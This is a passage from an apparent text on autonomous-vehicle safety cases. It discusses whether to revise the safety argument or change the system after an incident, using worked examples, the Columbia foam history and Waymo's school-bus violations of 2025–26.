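After an incident, the safety case no longer describes the system correctly, and the developer can change either one to make them match again. Suppose the safety case claims that the fleet enters closed roads at most once per 100,000 km, but it does so four times as often. Engineers can change the cars so that they stop at more closures, or they can rewrite the claim to allow one entry per 25,000 km. Rewriting is sometimes right, because the original claim was stricter than safety required. But rewriting takes an afternoon, while changing the software may take weeks of work and testing, so a team in a hurry can find a reason to rewrite almost any claim.

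### Three kinds of response

Ratiu and colleagues divide the possible responses into updates to the safety case and its indicators, updates to fleet operations, and updates to the system. System updates change the *implementation*, which is the system as built and run, including hardware, software, trained models and operating procedures.

| Response | Examples | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
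| Revise the argument or its indicators | Correct an assumed rate, add a missing claim, replace a poor metric | The car's behaviour |
| Restrict operation | Lower speeds, exclude an area or a kind of weather, inspect sensors more often | The fault, in a car that meets it less often |
| Change the implementation | Repair code, retrain a model, add a sensor, rewrite the remote assistants' instructions | Possibly a false claim that reviewers once accepted |

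A restriction usually gives the developer more time, but it can become permanent. If it does, the developer has narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), and the safety case needs a new claim that the car detects when it meets the excluded condition.

Revisions to the argument also differ in depth. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) distinguish recalibration, in which engineers correct an assumption or a threshold, from structural updates, in which they change the claims themselves. They expect many SPI violations early in commercial service to need only recalibration. That is plausible, since engineers have little data when they choose the first thresholds, but recalibration is also the response that is easiest to misuse. If a claim is missing because the company's template for all its safety cases omits it, Loba and colleagues would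 correct the template too, because other vehicles' safety cases may have the same gap.

They also hold that a developer should never operate a deployed system with an invalid safety argument. A team that takes three weeks to choose a response therefore needs a restriction or a temporary argument to keep operation acceptably safe during that time.

UL 4600 requires a process for responding but leaves the choice of response to the developer. According to Ratiu and colleagues, clause 16.3.2 covers using SPI data to improve the item. Clause 14.6.2 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates. When they analyse an update's effect on safety, they must also consider whether the SPIs need to change. A note elsewhere in the standard requires them to link SPI data to the configuration that produced it. Without that link, an engineer could add the kilometres from four software versions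 and present them as evidence for a fifth.

The scope statement, reproduced by the standards seller GlobalSpec, includes changes in the environment, such as new types of object. A safety case can therefore become false even if the car has not changed. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in a presentation for Edge Case Research, describe field feedback as improving the vehicle design, the safety case and the risk evaluation together.

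Koopman and Kane summarize the lesson of an SPI violation as "Better update your safety argument!" An update is nearly always necessary, because even when the car was at fault, reviewers had accepted a claim that turned out to be false. It is harder to decide whether updating the argument is enough.

### Four questions before accepting a revision

A developer can decide whether to revise the safety case or change the system by following a procedure written before any incident. Revising the argument is enough only if the reviewers can answer four questions satisfactorily.

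1. Is the observed behaviour acceptable on its merits, whatever the safety case says and however the event ended?
2. Does the total risk stay within the accepted level when the new fact is included?
3. Would the reviewers have approved the same revision before the event?
4. Who has agreed to it whose work does not depend on the schedule?

If the behaviour is unacceptable or the total risk is too high, the developer has to change the system and restrict the fleet until the change is ready. If reviewers would not have approved the revision to the safety case earlier, or no independent person agrees to it, the old claim stays and the developer keeps treating it as violated.

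Reviewers can judge behaviour on its merits by watching the recording before they read the relevant claim in the safety case. A car that waits two minutes behind a delivery van may be annoying but acceptable, while most people outside the company would find rolling through stop signs unacceptable, however well it was documented.

The risk calculation has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a developer accepts up to 10 injuries per 100 million km and estimates that known hazards cause 9.2. A newly discovered behaviour adds an estimated 0.5, bringing the total to 9.7. But if the 0.5 is based on a single event, the true figure could be nearly five times as high, or about 2.4, which would bring the total to 11.6. The developer also needs a running total of the risk it has accepted, because twenty exceptions that add 0.1 each would together add 2.

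An investigation can uncover new facts, so reviewers may properly accept a claim after an incident that they could not have supported earlier. The fair test is whether reviewers who knew those facts, but not that this particular event had ended harmlessly, would have approved the revision. One way to apply it is to give the proposed text and the data to a safety engineer who has not heard about the event. Anyone revising a safety case after an incident has evidence before they formulate the new argument, and Loba and colleagues relay a warning that people who work in this order tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have.

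UL 4600's independent assessor only partly provides the independent agreement, because the assessor mainly audits. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the substantive technical assessment uses expertise within the development team. A developer could conform to the standard and still let people who have promised a launch date decide whether to revise the safety case or change the system. The developer should give someone outside the launch team the power to refuse a revision, and record that person's name and reasons.

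### Three worked cases

Loba and colleagues describe automated trucks that drive between depots and whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. A truck that detects heavy snow should carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over and stopping. One possible SPI is the share of time in heavy snow during which trucks fail to detect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 1% and the fleet's recorded figure is 3%.

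In one version of the story, the recordings show that nearly all the missed time comes from the first ten seconds of a snow shower, before the snow has affected the tyres or sensors. The rest of the safety case requires the truck to detect the snow only within a minute. The engineers should revise the indicator, because its metric counts seconds that do not matter. They could instead measure the share of showers that a truck fails to detect within a minute. If they find no failures in 400 recorded showers, the rule of three puts the true share below 0.75% with 95% confidence. A reviewer who had seen these recordings before launch would probably have chosen the new metric. The team should keep calculating the old one in case the missed time starts to grow.

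In another version, the trucks fail to detect heavy snow for many minutes at night, so they keep driving in conditions they cannot handle and never start the manoeuvre. Raising the threshold to 4% would remove the violation, but the trucks would still be driving in the snow. Loba and colleagues say that a detection rate this poor may call for a narrower ODD or different sensors. The developer could stop night trips when heavy snow is forecast, then add a sensor that works in the dark. The new sensor would need its own claims and evidence.

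The incident with the taxi in the closed street requires changes to both the safety case and the system. The safety case relied on two protections, the map and the camera. Suppose that the fleet encounters one closed road per 1,000 km, that a taxi enters it only if both protections fail, and that the failures are independent.

| Situation (hypothetical) | Closures missing from the map | Closures the camera misses | Entries into closed roads |
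|---|---|---|---|
| What the safety case assumed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1 per 1,000,000 km |
| What investigators found | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 per 25,000 km |
| After repairing the map upload | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 per 50,000 km |
| After also retraining the camera software | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 per 200,000 km |

Repairing the upload cannot bring the map back to 1 in 50, because some road crews never tell the city about their closures. The developer cannot control this, so it must correct the assumption in the safety case. It must also retrain the camera software, since the claim allows only one entry per 100,000 km. With both changes the fleet meets the claim, with a margin of two instead of ten. That margin assumes that the map and the camera miss closures independently, which is doubtful. A crew that closes a road at short notice may be more likely both to skip the call to the city and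 to put out a poor sign. The developer should therefore add an indicator for closures that both the map and the camera missed.

### The Space Shuttle's foam

NASA's handling of foam on the Space Shuttle shows how a series of revisions can end in a disaster. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The specification prohibited any debris from the critical part of the tank, apart from normal heating losses, and required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only very small impacts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to accept the foam strikes without meeting that specification.

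On the Space Shuttle's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known this would happen. In 1983, a piece of foam about 48 by 30 cm came off the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand where the orbiter's front attachment meets the tank. NASA logged this as an in-flight anomaly, which it had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the orbiter, and the closure papers did not mention correcting the loss of foam.

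A larger piece fell from the same ramp in 1992 and caused the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history. Two NASA groups closed their anomalies on different grounds. One called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the other said that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Only the first group acknowledged a danger. By then, many people at NASA regarded foam strikes as a maintenance matter and as "in-family", meaning a familiar problem that they believed they understood.

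NASA also tried to change the tank. Engineers made small vent holes to release trapped gas, and after heavy tile damage in 1997 the agency began flight tests to solve the problem. The foam fix did not work, and NASA eventually closed that anomaly as an accepted risk too.

In October 2002 the ramp shed foam again, and the piece damaged insulation on one of the booster rockets. NASA had treated every earlier ramp loss it noticed as an in-flight anomaly, but this time managers only asked the tank project to find the cause. The answer was due on 5 December, after the next launch, which was planned for 10 November. The deadline was later moved again, to after the second flight. The Board found that the tight schedule for assembling the International Space Station appeared to have influenced the decision to keep flying.

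At the review before the next launch, the tank project argued that foam had never caused serious damage in 112 flights and, falsely, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that the ramp would not shed foam, but left three known losses out of its calculation. The Board later found that the ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%.

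The record of harmless strikes was also much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. There were six known losses of foam from the ramp before Columbia's last flight, including two that NASA had overlooked. Even if each loss had a 39% chance of causing serious damage, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the six did. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the left ramp broke a hole in its wing. The orbiter broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

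In her earlier study of the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a small departure from the rules, nothing bad follows, and the departure becomes the standard by which they judge the next one. Each group at NASA only had to decide that the latest foam strike was much like earlier ones, so nobody had to decide that a briefcase-sized piece was safe.

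NASA would have struggled with the four questions at almost any point. The behaviour violated the specification, and the engineers of 1981 would probably not have approved it in advance. The total risk was unknown, because nobody updated the relevant hazard analysis after the strike in October 2002. The Board noted that NASA had a process for revising hazard analyses after a design change, but not after an anomaly. Independent agreement was no safeguard either, because Shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, according to the Board's chapter *The Accident's Organizational Causes*.

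A change to the system can also leave a false assumption in place. In 1988 debris from a booster rocket knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath, and the mission's commander later said the heat might otherwise have burned through. NASA switched to an improved booster material and closed the issue. But the event had also shown that debris could nearly destroy an orbiter, and managers did not apply that lesson to foam.

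### The cost of changing the system

After the Columbia accident, NASA changed the Shuttle's tank. According to BTW Media, when the Shuttle returned to flight, the tank shed a large piece of foam from a different area, and NASA had to redesign it again. A developer should also expect some of its own repairs to work less well than hoped, and some to do harm.

Suppose a fault causes one injury per 100 million km and an update would remove it, but one update in 20 introduces a new fault that testers miss. Suppose each new fault causes 10 injuries per 100 million km until someone finds it. The expected harm from the update is then 10/20 = 0.5 injuries per 100 million km during that period, so the update is worth making, although the risk of a new fault halves its expected benefit. If the original fault caused only 0.3 injuries per 100 million km, a rushed update would on average make the fleet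 more dangerous, and the developer would do better to include the repair in the next planned release and restrict operation in the meantime.

The effects of retraining a model are harder to contain than those of editing a line of code. A network that has seen more folding signs may start to mistake a café's pavement board for a road closure, causing the car to brake. Overall scores can hide such mistakes. If a retrained model changes its answer in 1,000 of a million recorded scenes, correcting 600 mistakes and making 400 new ones, its score improves. Engineers still need to examine the 400 new mistakes, because they may be more dangerous than the ones it corrected.

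An update also weakens the evidence from earlier driving, as Koopman points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter, accepting tests as support for a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Engineers can fit a model to the trend in reliability across versions, but each new version might reverse the trend, so each needs some road testing of its own. For machine-learning components, the 2021 paper says that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed.

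An update may leave large parts of the safety argument untouched, so a fleet with weekly updates can still accumulate evidence for those parts. For example, a repair to the map upload does not alter the brakes, so the evidence about stopping distances remains good. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains that developers traditionally check by hand whether the evidence still supports each claim, whether the argument reflects any new requirements, and whether its logic still holds.

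Software can do part of the work of updating a safety case after a system change. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that compares models of the old and new systems, follows the links from the changed parts to the safety case, and marks each element for revision, rechecking or reuse. If those links are missing or wrong, the marks may be wrong too. The algorithm is probably most useful for a modular system, since changing a single network that does all the driving would require rechecking nearly every claim.

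### Showing that a fix worked

Suppose an event occurred once per 2 million km before a fix, and the fleet then drives 6 million km without another. By the rule of three, this shows at 95% confidence only that the rate is no worse than before. To show a tenfold reduction, to once per 20 million km, the fleet must drive 3 × 20 = 60 million km without the event.

| What the developer wants to show at 95% confidence | Clean distance needed | 2,500 cars at 300 km a day | 100 cars at 200 km a day |
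|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse | 6 million km | 8 days | 300 days |
| The rate has at least halved | 12 million km | 16 days | 600 days |
| The rate has fallen at least tenfold | 60 million km | 80 days | 8 years |

With weekly updates, even the larger fleet drives only 5.25 million km on each version. If the developer treated every version as new, it could not show before the next update that the rate was no worse.

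These distances are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if the old rate were known. If that rate comes from a single event in 2 million km, the developer needs 38 million clean km to show any improvement. If nothing had changed, the event would have been equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined 40 million km, so the chance of it falling in the first 2 million would be 5%. Five events in 10 million km give the same estimated rate much more precisely, and the developer would then need only 8.2 million clean km.

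A good fix may also fail the test. If the fix cuts the rate tenfold, the fleet should have about three more events in 60 million km, with only a 5% chance of having none. One event raises the distance needed to about 95 million km. Using more elaborate methods, Salako and Zhao (2022) similarly find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that confidence in a system is very sensitive to failures, and that each additional failure requires significantly more testing.

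A quiet period after a fix can also be a coincidence. Developers tend to act after a cluster of events, and a month with three events is likely to be followed by a quieter one even if the fix does nothing. Roadworks may also be less common in winter. Comparing events per closed road instead of per month removes some of the seasonal effect.

### Evidence that can fill the gap

Counting encounters instead of kilometres makes it possible to test a fix without waiting for the fleet. Suppose the event can happen only when a car meets a worker with a portable stop sign, and a car meets one once per 2,000 km. The old failure rate then works out to one in 1,000 encounters. Showing a tenfold reduction still requires 30,000 encounters without a failure, and the fleet would have to drive 60 million km to meet that many. But if the developer has 30,000 recorded encounters, it can run the new software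 on them. At 20 seconds each, that takes about a week on one computer, and much less if the work is split across many.

The recordings must include the encounters that the old software missed. Searching the archive with that software would find mostly signs it could already recognise, so engineers need another way to find the rest, such as the city's list of roadworks. Replay also can't show how a worker would have reacted if the car had behaved differently. The developer needs simulation or trials with staff on a closed track to test that.

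The tests should vary more than the details that engineers noticed in the original event. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a system can learn to beat a fixed test, and that changing the traffic layout may not reveal whether the perception software has done so. They also want evidence that a system passed each kind of test because it worked safely and not by chance. A developer could require the car to recognise the sign at least 50 metres away in every trial, even if stopping at 20 metres would have counted as a pass. Recording how this distance varies also gives more information per trial than counting failures.

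Some evidence from before the change may still be useful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) look for a way to give old evidence partial weight instead of reusing it in full or discarding it. In their example, a car has driven in winter and now drives in summer. An assessor starts 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. Many starting beliefs fit these figures, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

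After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raise that confidence to about 89.9%. The researchers estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios add as much confidence as roughly 120 summer ones would, and further winter driving would add progressively less.

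This example keeps the software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. If the method were applied to a fix, the 90% would be the assessor's confidence that the new software is no worse than the old, which is much of what the developer wants to show. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions earlier work on changed vehicles that relies on assuming the change is an improvement. The method makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to justify it with replays, tests and an analysis of what changed.

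The same survey describes staged deployment, in which a developer limits exposure at first and expands it as evidence of safe operation builds up. Suppose a fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 300 km a day, receives an update with a new fault that appears once per 100,000 km. If the developer first installs it on 125 cars, those cars will have about three such events in eight days, with a 95% chance of at least one, whereas the whole fleet would have had about 60. But the other 2,375 cars keep the fault the update was meant to fix for those eight days, so a staged release works best alongside a restriction on the cars that are still waiting.

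The developer should decide before the release what would count as failure. If it claims a tenfold reduction from once per 2 million km, there is a 26% chance of at least one more event in the first 6 million km even if the claim is true. The chance of two or more is only about 4%, so the developer should stop believing the claim if that happens. A claim to have eliminated the cause is stronger, and a single recurrence from the same cause refutes it. One robotaxi developer was in that position when its vehicles kept passing stopped school buses after software fixes.

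## A worked case: robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In the first three months of the 2025–26 school year, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo's robotaxis illegally passing a stopped bus. More followed after Waymo had updated every affected car. The company says none of these events led to a collision.

An American school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Some also have a crossing arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

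Waymo has not published its safety case, so outsiders can't check which claim these events contradicted. It presumably contains a claim about stopping for school buses. But that claim might only be that the cars pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do, and a few violations would be consistent with it.

### How the events came to light

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody supervising it approached the right side of a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side. As children were getting off, it passed near them and the crossing arm, and then passed the stop arm.

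NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. Its file listed one incident, no crashes and no injuries. The fleet was driving about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week, so the investigators thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

The Atlanta event prompted the Austin school district to review its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. The 19 videos date from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). The district mails violation notices to the vehicle's registered owner, so the notices went to Waymo.

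Waymo says it found the problem through its own monitoring. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. This may or may not be the Atlanta event. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars passed extended stop arms and identified a cause.

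Waymo was therefore already tracking something like a safety performance indicator for school buses. The rise also suggests that the earlier rate was not zero, though Waymo has not published the figures or any threshold. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo reacted only once public pressure began. The filing doesn't settle this, because it dates the engineers' discovery only to October, and they could have made it before or after NHTSA opened its investigation.

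### How serious the events could have been

The most worrying Austin video shows a Waymo car driving past a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Lawyers for the school district, Austin ISD, described it in a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

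Waymo accepts that passing a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision, but it told NHTSA that the sensors that detect and avoid pedestrians remained fully functional as its cars went by. Waymo was relying on this safeguard, which aviation analysts would score as a barrier, but most of these events did not visibly test it.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 gives some idea of how well that safeguard works. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before hitting her, as reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

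If Waymo's account is accurate, the safeguard probably made the crash less severe but did not prevent it. A school bus hides a child at least as well as an SUV does. The lack of collisions in Austin is also weak evidence of safety, since 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 12% per pass.

### Waymo kept its service running

In its letter, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, Waymo refused. Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment. Schools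 in Atlanta made a similar request.

The hours in the Austin demand add up to about a third of the day, a large restriction for a taxi company. Koopman suggests narrower restrictions. Waymo could have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain (ODD) until it had a proven fix, so that its cars would avoid them where possible and shut down safely on meeting one. The district has a bus-tracking app and publishes its stops with estimated times, so the cars could have kept away from many buses. They could also have treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights showed. Waymo has not explained publicly why it rejected options like these.

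The company did have a procedure for restricting service. In 2026, after problems around construction zones, its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the root causes, according to a later recall filing (NHTSA, 2026). Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, after about nine days of software updates.

### The causes Waymo gave

Waymo first explained the Atlanta event by saying that its car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign from its angle of approach, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. In December the company gave NHTSA a different explanation for the wider problem.

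Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A car would slow or stop for a school bus, and the software would then predict what the bus and other vehicles would do next. If the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, it moved the car on, even though the stop arm was still out. Waymo says that the feature already existed and that the problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts the behaviour of others. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September.

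This sounds like a functional insufficiency, since every component worked and the car was following a rule that is sensible near a fire engine. It also shows how a change in one part of the software can undermine a claim about another part.

But it can't easily explain all the events. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The school district had 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause or Waymo had not yet connected them to this one. Austin's videos also start about a month before most of the fleet had the August release, and Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations since May, three months before the release.

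The videos raise further doubts. Koopman writes that in many of them the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. He adds that a school bus does not leave until its door has closed and its signals are off, so a waiting car isn't delaying it. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, a school district official said that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, and that some went past without stopping at all.

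### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The best-documented event happened after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, five of them with human drivers.

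The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report does not establish what the assistant could see or how long they had to look. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says that a car can't be expected to catch an assistant's error of this kind, because the car had requested help when it was uncertain. That seems right about recognising the signals, but the car had already stopped and could have waited until the bus moved off without recognising them. An analyst using CAST would ask why one person's answer was enough to move the car from a safe position.

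The January event is evidence that Waymo's cars still passed stopped buses after the fix, but it does not show whether the fault described in the recall remained.

### The software fix and the violations that followed

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way for other vehicles over remaining stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November.

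On 5 November the company also assured the Austin school district by letter that updates were in place. The district counted five violations after that letter, all by 14 November, and concluded that the software wasn't working. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because some cars still had the old version on 14 November.

In a violation on 1 December, the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo car went past, a district official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January, School Transportation News put the total at 24 violations and Blad put it at 23. One of the January violations involved a bus on a special-needs route.

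| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School starts in Austin, and the period covered by the 19 videos begins |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives round a school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that service stop during bus hours |
| 1 December | Austin's 20th violation, the first after the correction was complete |
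| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more violations in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

The December recall was the legal record of the November software correction, which every affected vehicle already had, and it added no new software. Koopman counts the first fix and the recall as two failed attempts, and several news reports also treat the recall as a further repair. According to Waymo, however, there had been only one repair by then.

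In January the company claimed a "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures neither confirm this nor rule it out. Violations had averaged 1.5 a week before the update, and there were about five in the eight weeks after it. If three of those weeks were school holidays, a fleet that had not improved would have had seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

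### Collecting training data with the school district

Waymo met the Austin school district in December, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In a statement that Koopman quotes, the company says the two collected data together on "various light patterns and conditions", presumably to help the cars recognise an active school bus more reliably.

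The violations continued, and on 29 March 2026 WIRED reported that the district's help with training had not worked. Koopman cites the article as an example of retraining that fails to fix a known problem. He says the reason is still unclear, but suspects a single end-to-end network. Such a network can learn an unwanted behaviour, and engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would remove it. This remains speculation, because how far Waymo relies on end-to-end learning isn't public.

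A simpler possibility is that the recordings of flashing lights didn't address the fault. They help a car tell whether a bus is active, but the fault in the recall affected cars that had already yielded to the bus and then moved. The recordings also can't prevent an assistant's wrong answer, except by reducing how often the car requests help. The January violations are a poor test in any case, because Waymo would have needed time to retrain, check and install the software.

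### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo's main defence has been that its cars are safer than human drivers. In December it cited a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the fleet handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that he was confident it handled them better than human drivers.

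The crash figures are relevant, since a fleet that rarely injures pedestrians is probably good at avoiding them. But Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its 100 million or more miles with earlier software. If the problem began with the August release, as Waymo says, driving before then couldn't have revealed it. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman also warns that a good average can hide *risk hot spots*, which are patterns of incidents with a common feature. He considers them especially serious when the risk falls on a vulnerable group such as children.

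Waymo has not published the data behind its claim about school buses, but Koopman has tried to test the claim without it. Austin's 24 violations came from a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, while he puts the figure for human drivers at roughly 1 per 100. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its cars averaged about 1,000 miles (1,600 km) each per week on NHTSA's figures, perhaps four times as much as an ordinary American car. Adjusting for mileage lowers Waymo's figure to about 3 per 100, which is still worse than human drivers.

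Koopman also cites the school district's finding that about 98% of drivers who received a violation did not receive a second, and concludes that people are easier to train than robotaxis. The figure can't support that conclusion, because if about 1% of cars are caught in a given period, roughly 99% of drivers caught once would avoid a second violation even if the fine had no effect on their driving.

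Robotaxis and human drivers should be compared by violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo in December how many such encounters each vehicle had had. If "thousands" means 3,000 encounters a week nationwide and Austin's cars had a proportional share, they illegally passed roughly one in every 130 stopped buses they encountered in the autumn. The equivalent rate for human drivers would show whether Peña was right.

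### Decisions that depended on the definition

In the same request, NHTSA wrote that it was concerned about "unexpected driving behaviors" that might increase the risk of a crash, which is close to UL 4600's idea of an incident. It asked about every known allegation that a Waymo car had passed a bus that was loading, unloading or showing its stop arm, whether or not a child was nearby. Someone who counted only harm would have made several of the decisions in this case differently.

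| Decision | What happened | If only harm had counted |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to track passes | Waymo monitored how often its cars passed extended stop arms | No reason to keep the count |
| Whether to investigate | NHTSA opened a case on one event without a crash | No case |
| How fast to correct the software | Waymo did not wait for the next regular release | The correction could have waited |
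| Whether to recall | Waymo filed a recall with no known collision | Probably no recall |
| Whether to restrict service | Waymo continued during bus hours | The same |

Only the decision to keep driving was the same as it would have been under a harm-based definition. Waymo's public arguments at the time also relied on outcomes, citing the absence of collisions and a comparison with human drivers. Its Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before deciding on the recall, but the company hasn't disclosed how much weight the board gave this.

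If Waymo had counted the passes as incidents, it would have had to treat its claim about school buses as false from October. Until it had evidence that the fix worked, it would also have had to restrict the cars or find a temporary argument for running them, but not necessarily suspend service. Waymo may have written such an argument, in which case the violation on 1 December was a reason to reopen it. The company responded publicly by filing a recall for the software that the car in that violation already had.

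The definition also affected how quickly NHTSA learned of each event. Waymo reported the Santa Monica crash to NHTSA on the day it happened, and the agency opened an investigation six days later. The Atlanta event did not count as a crash under the federal order. NHTSA learned of it from the media and opened a case 25 days after it happened.

### The position in November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will also investigate the causes of those later incidents.

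*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, points out that the published filing does not show the total. But if NHTSA counted all 19 violations in Austin's November letter, there must have been at least 20 after the correction, about four times as many as Austin had reported by mid-January.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is better evidence than its claim in January, because at the previous autumn's rate, Austin alone would have produced about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and November. The improvement may have come from better software, better remote assistance or cars that keep away from buses, but Waymo has not disclosed which. Citations also depend on cameras, so the lack of them is weak evidence about cities whose buses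 have no cameras.

NHTSA's query was still open on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The NTSB had expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January, so its findings are due in early 2027 at the earliest. Also on 20 November, Waymo announced a recall because its cars might enter and keep driving in closed freeway lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from those events, but it had already halted freeway service across the United States after California barred its cars from the state's freeways.
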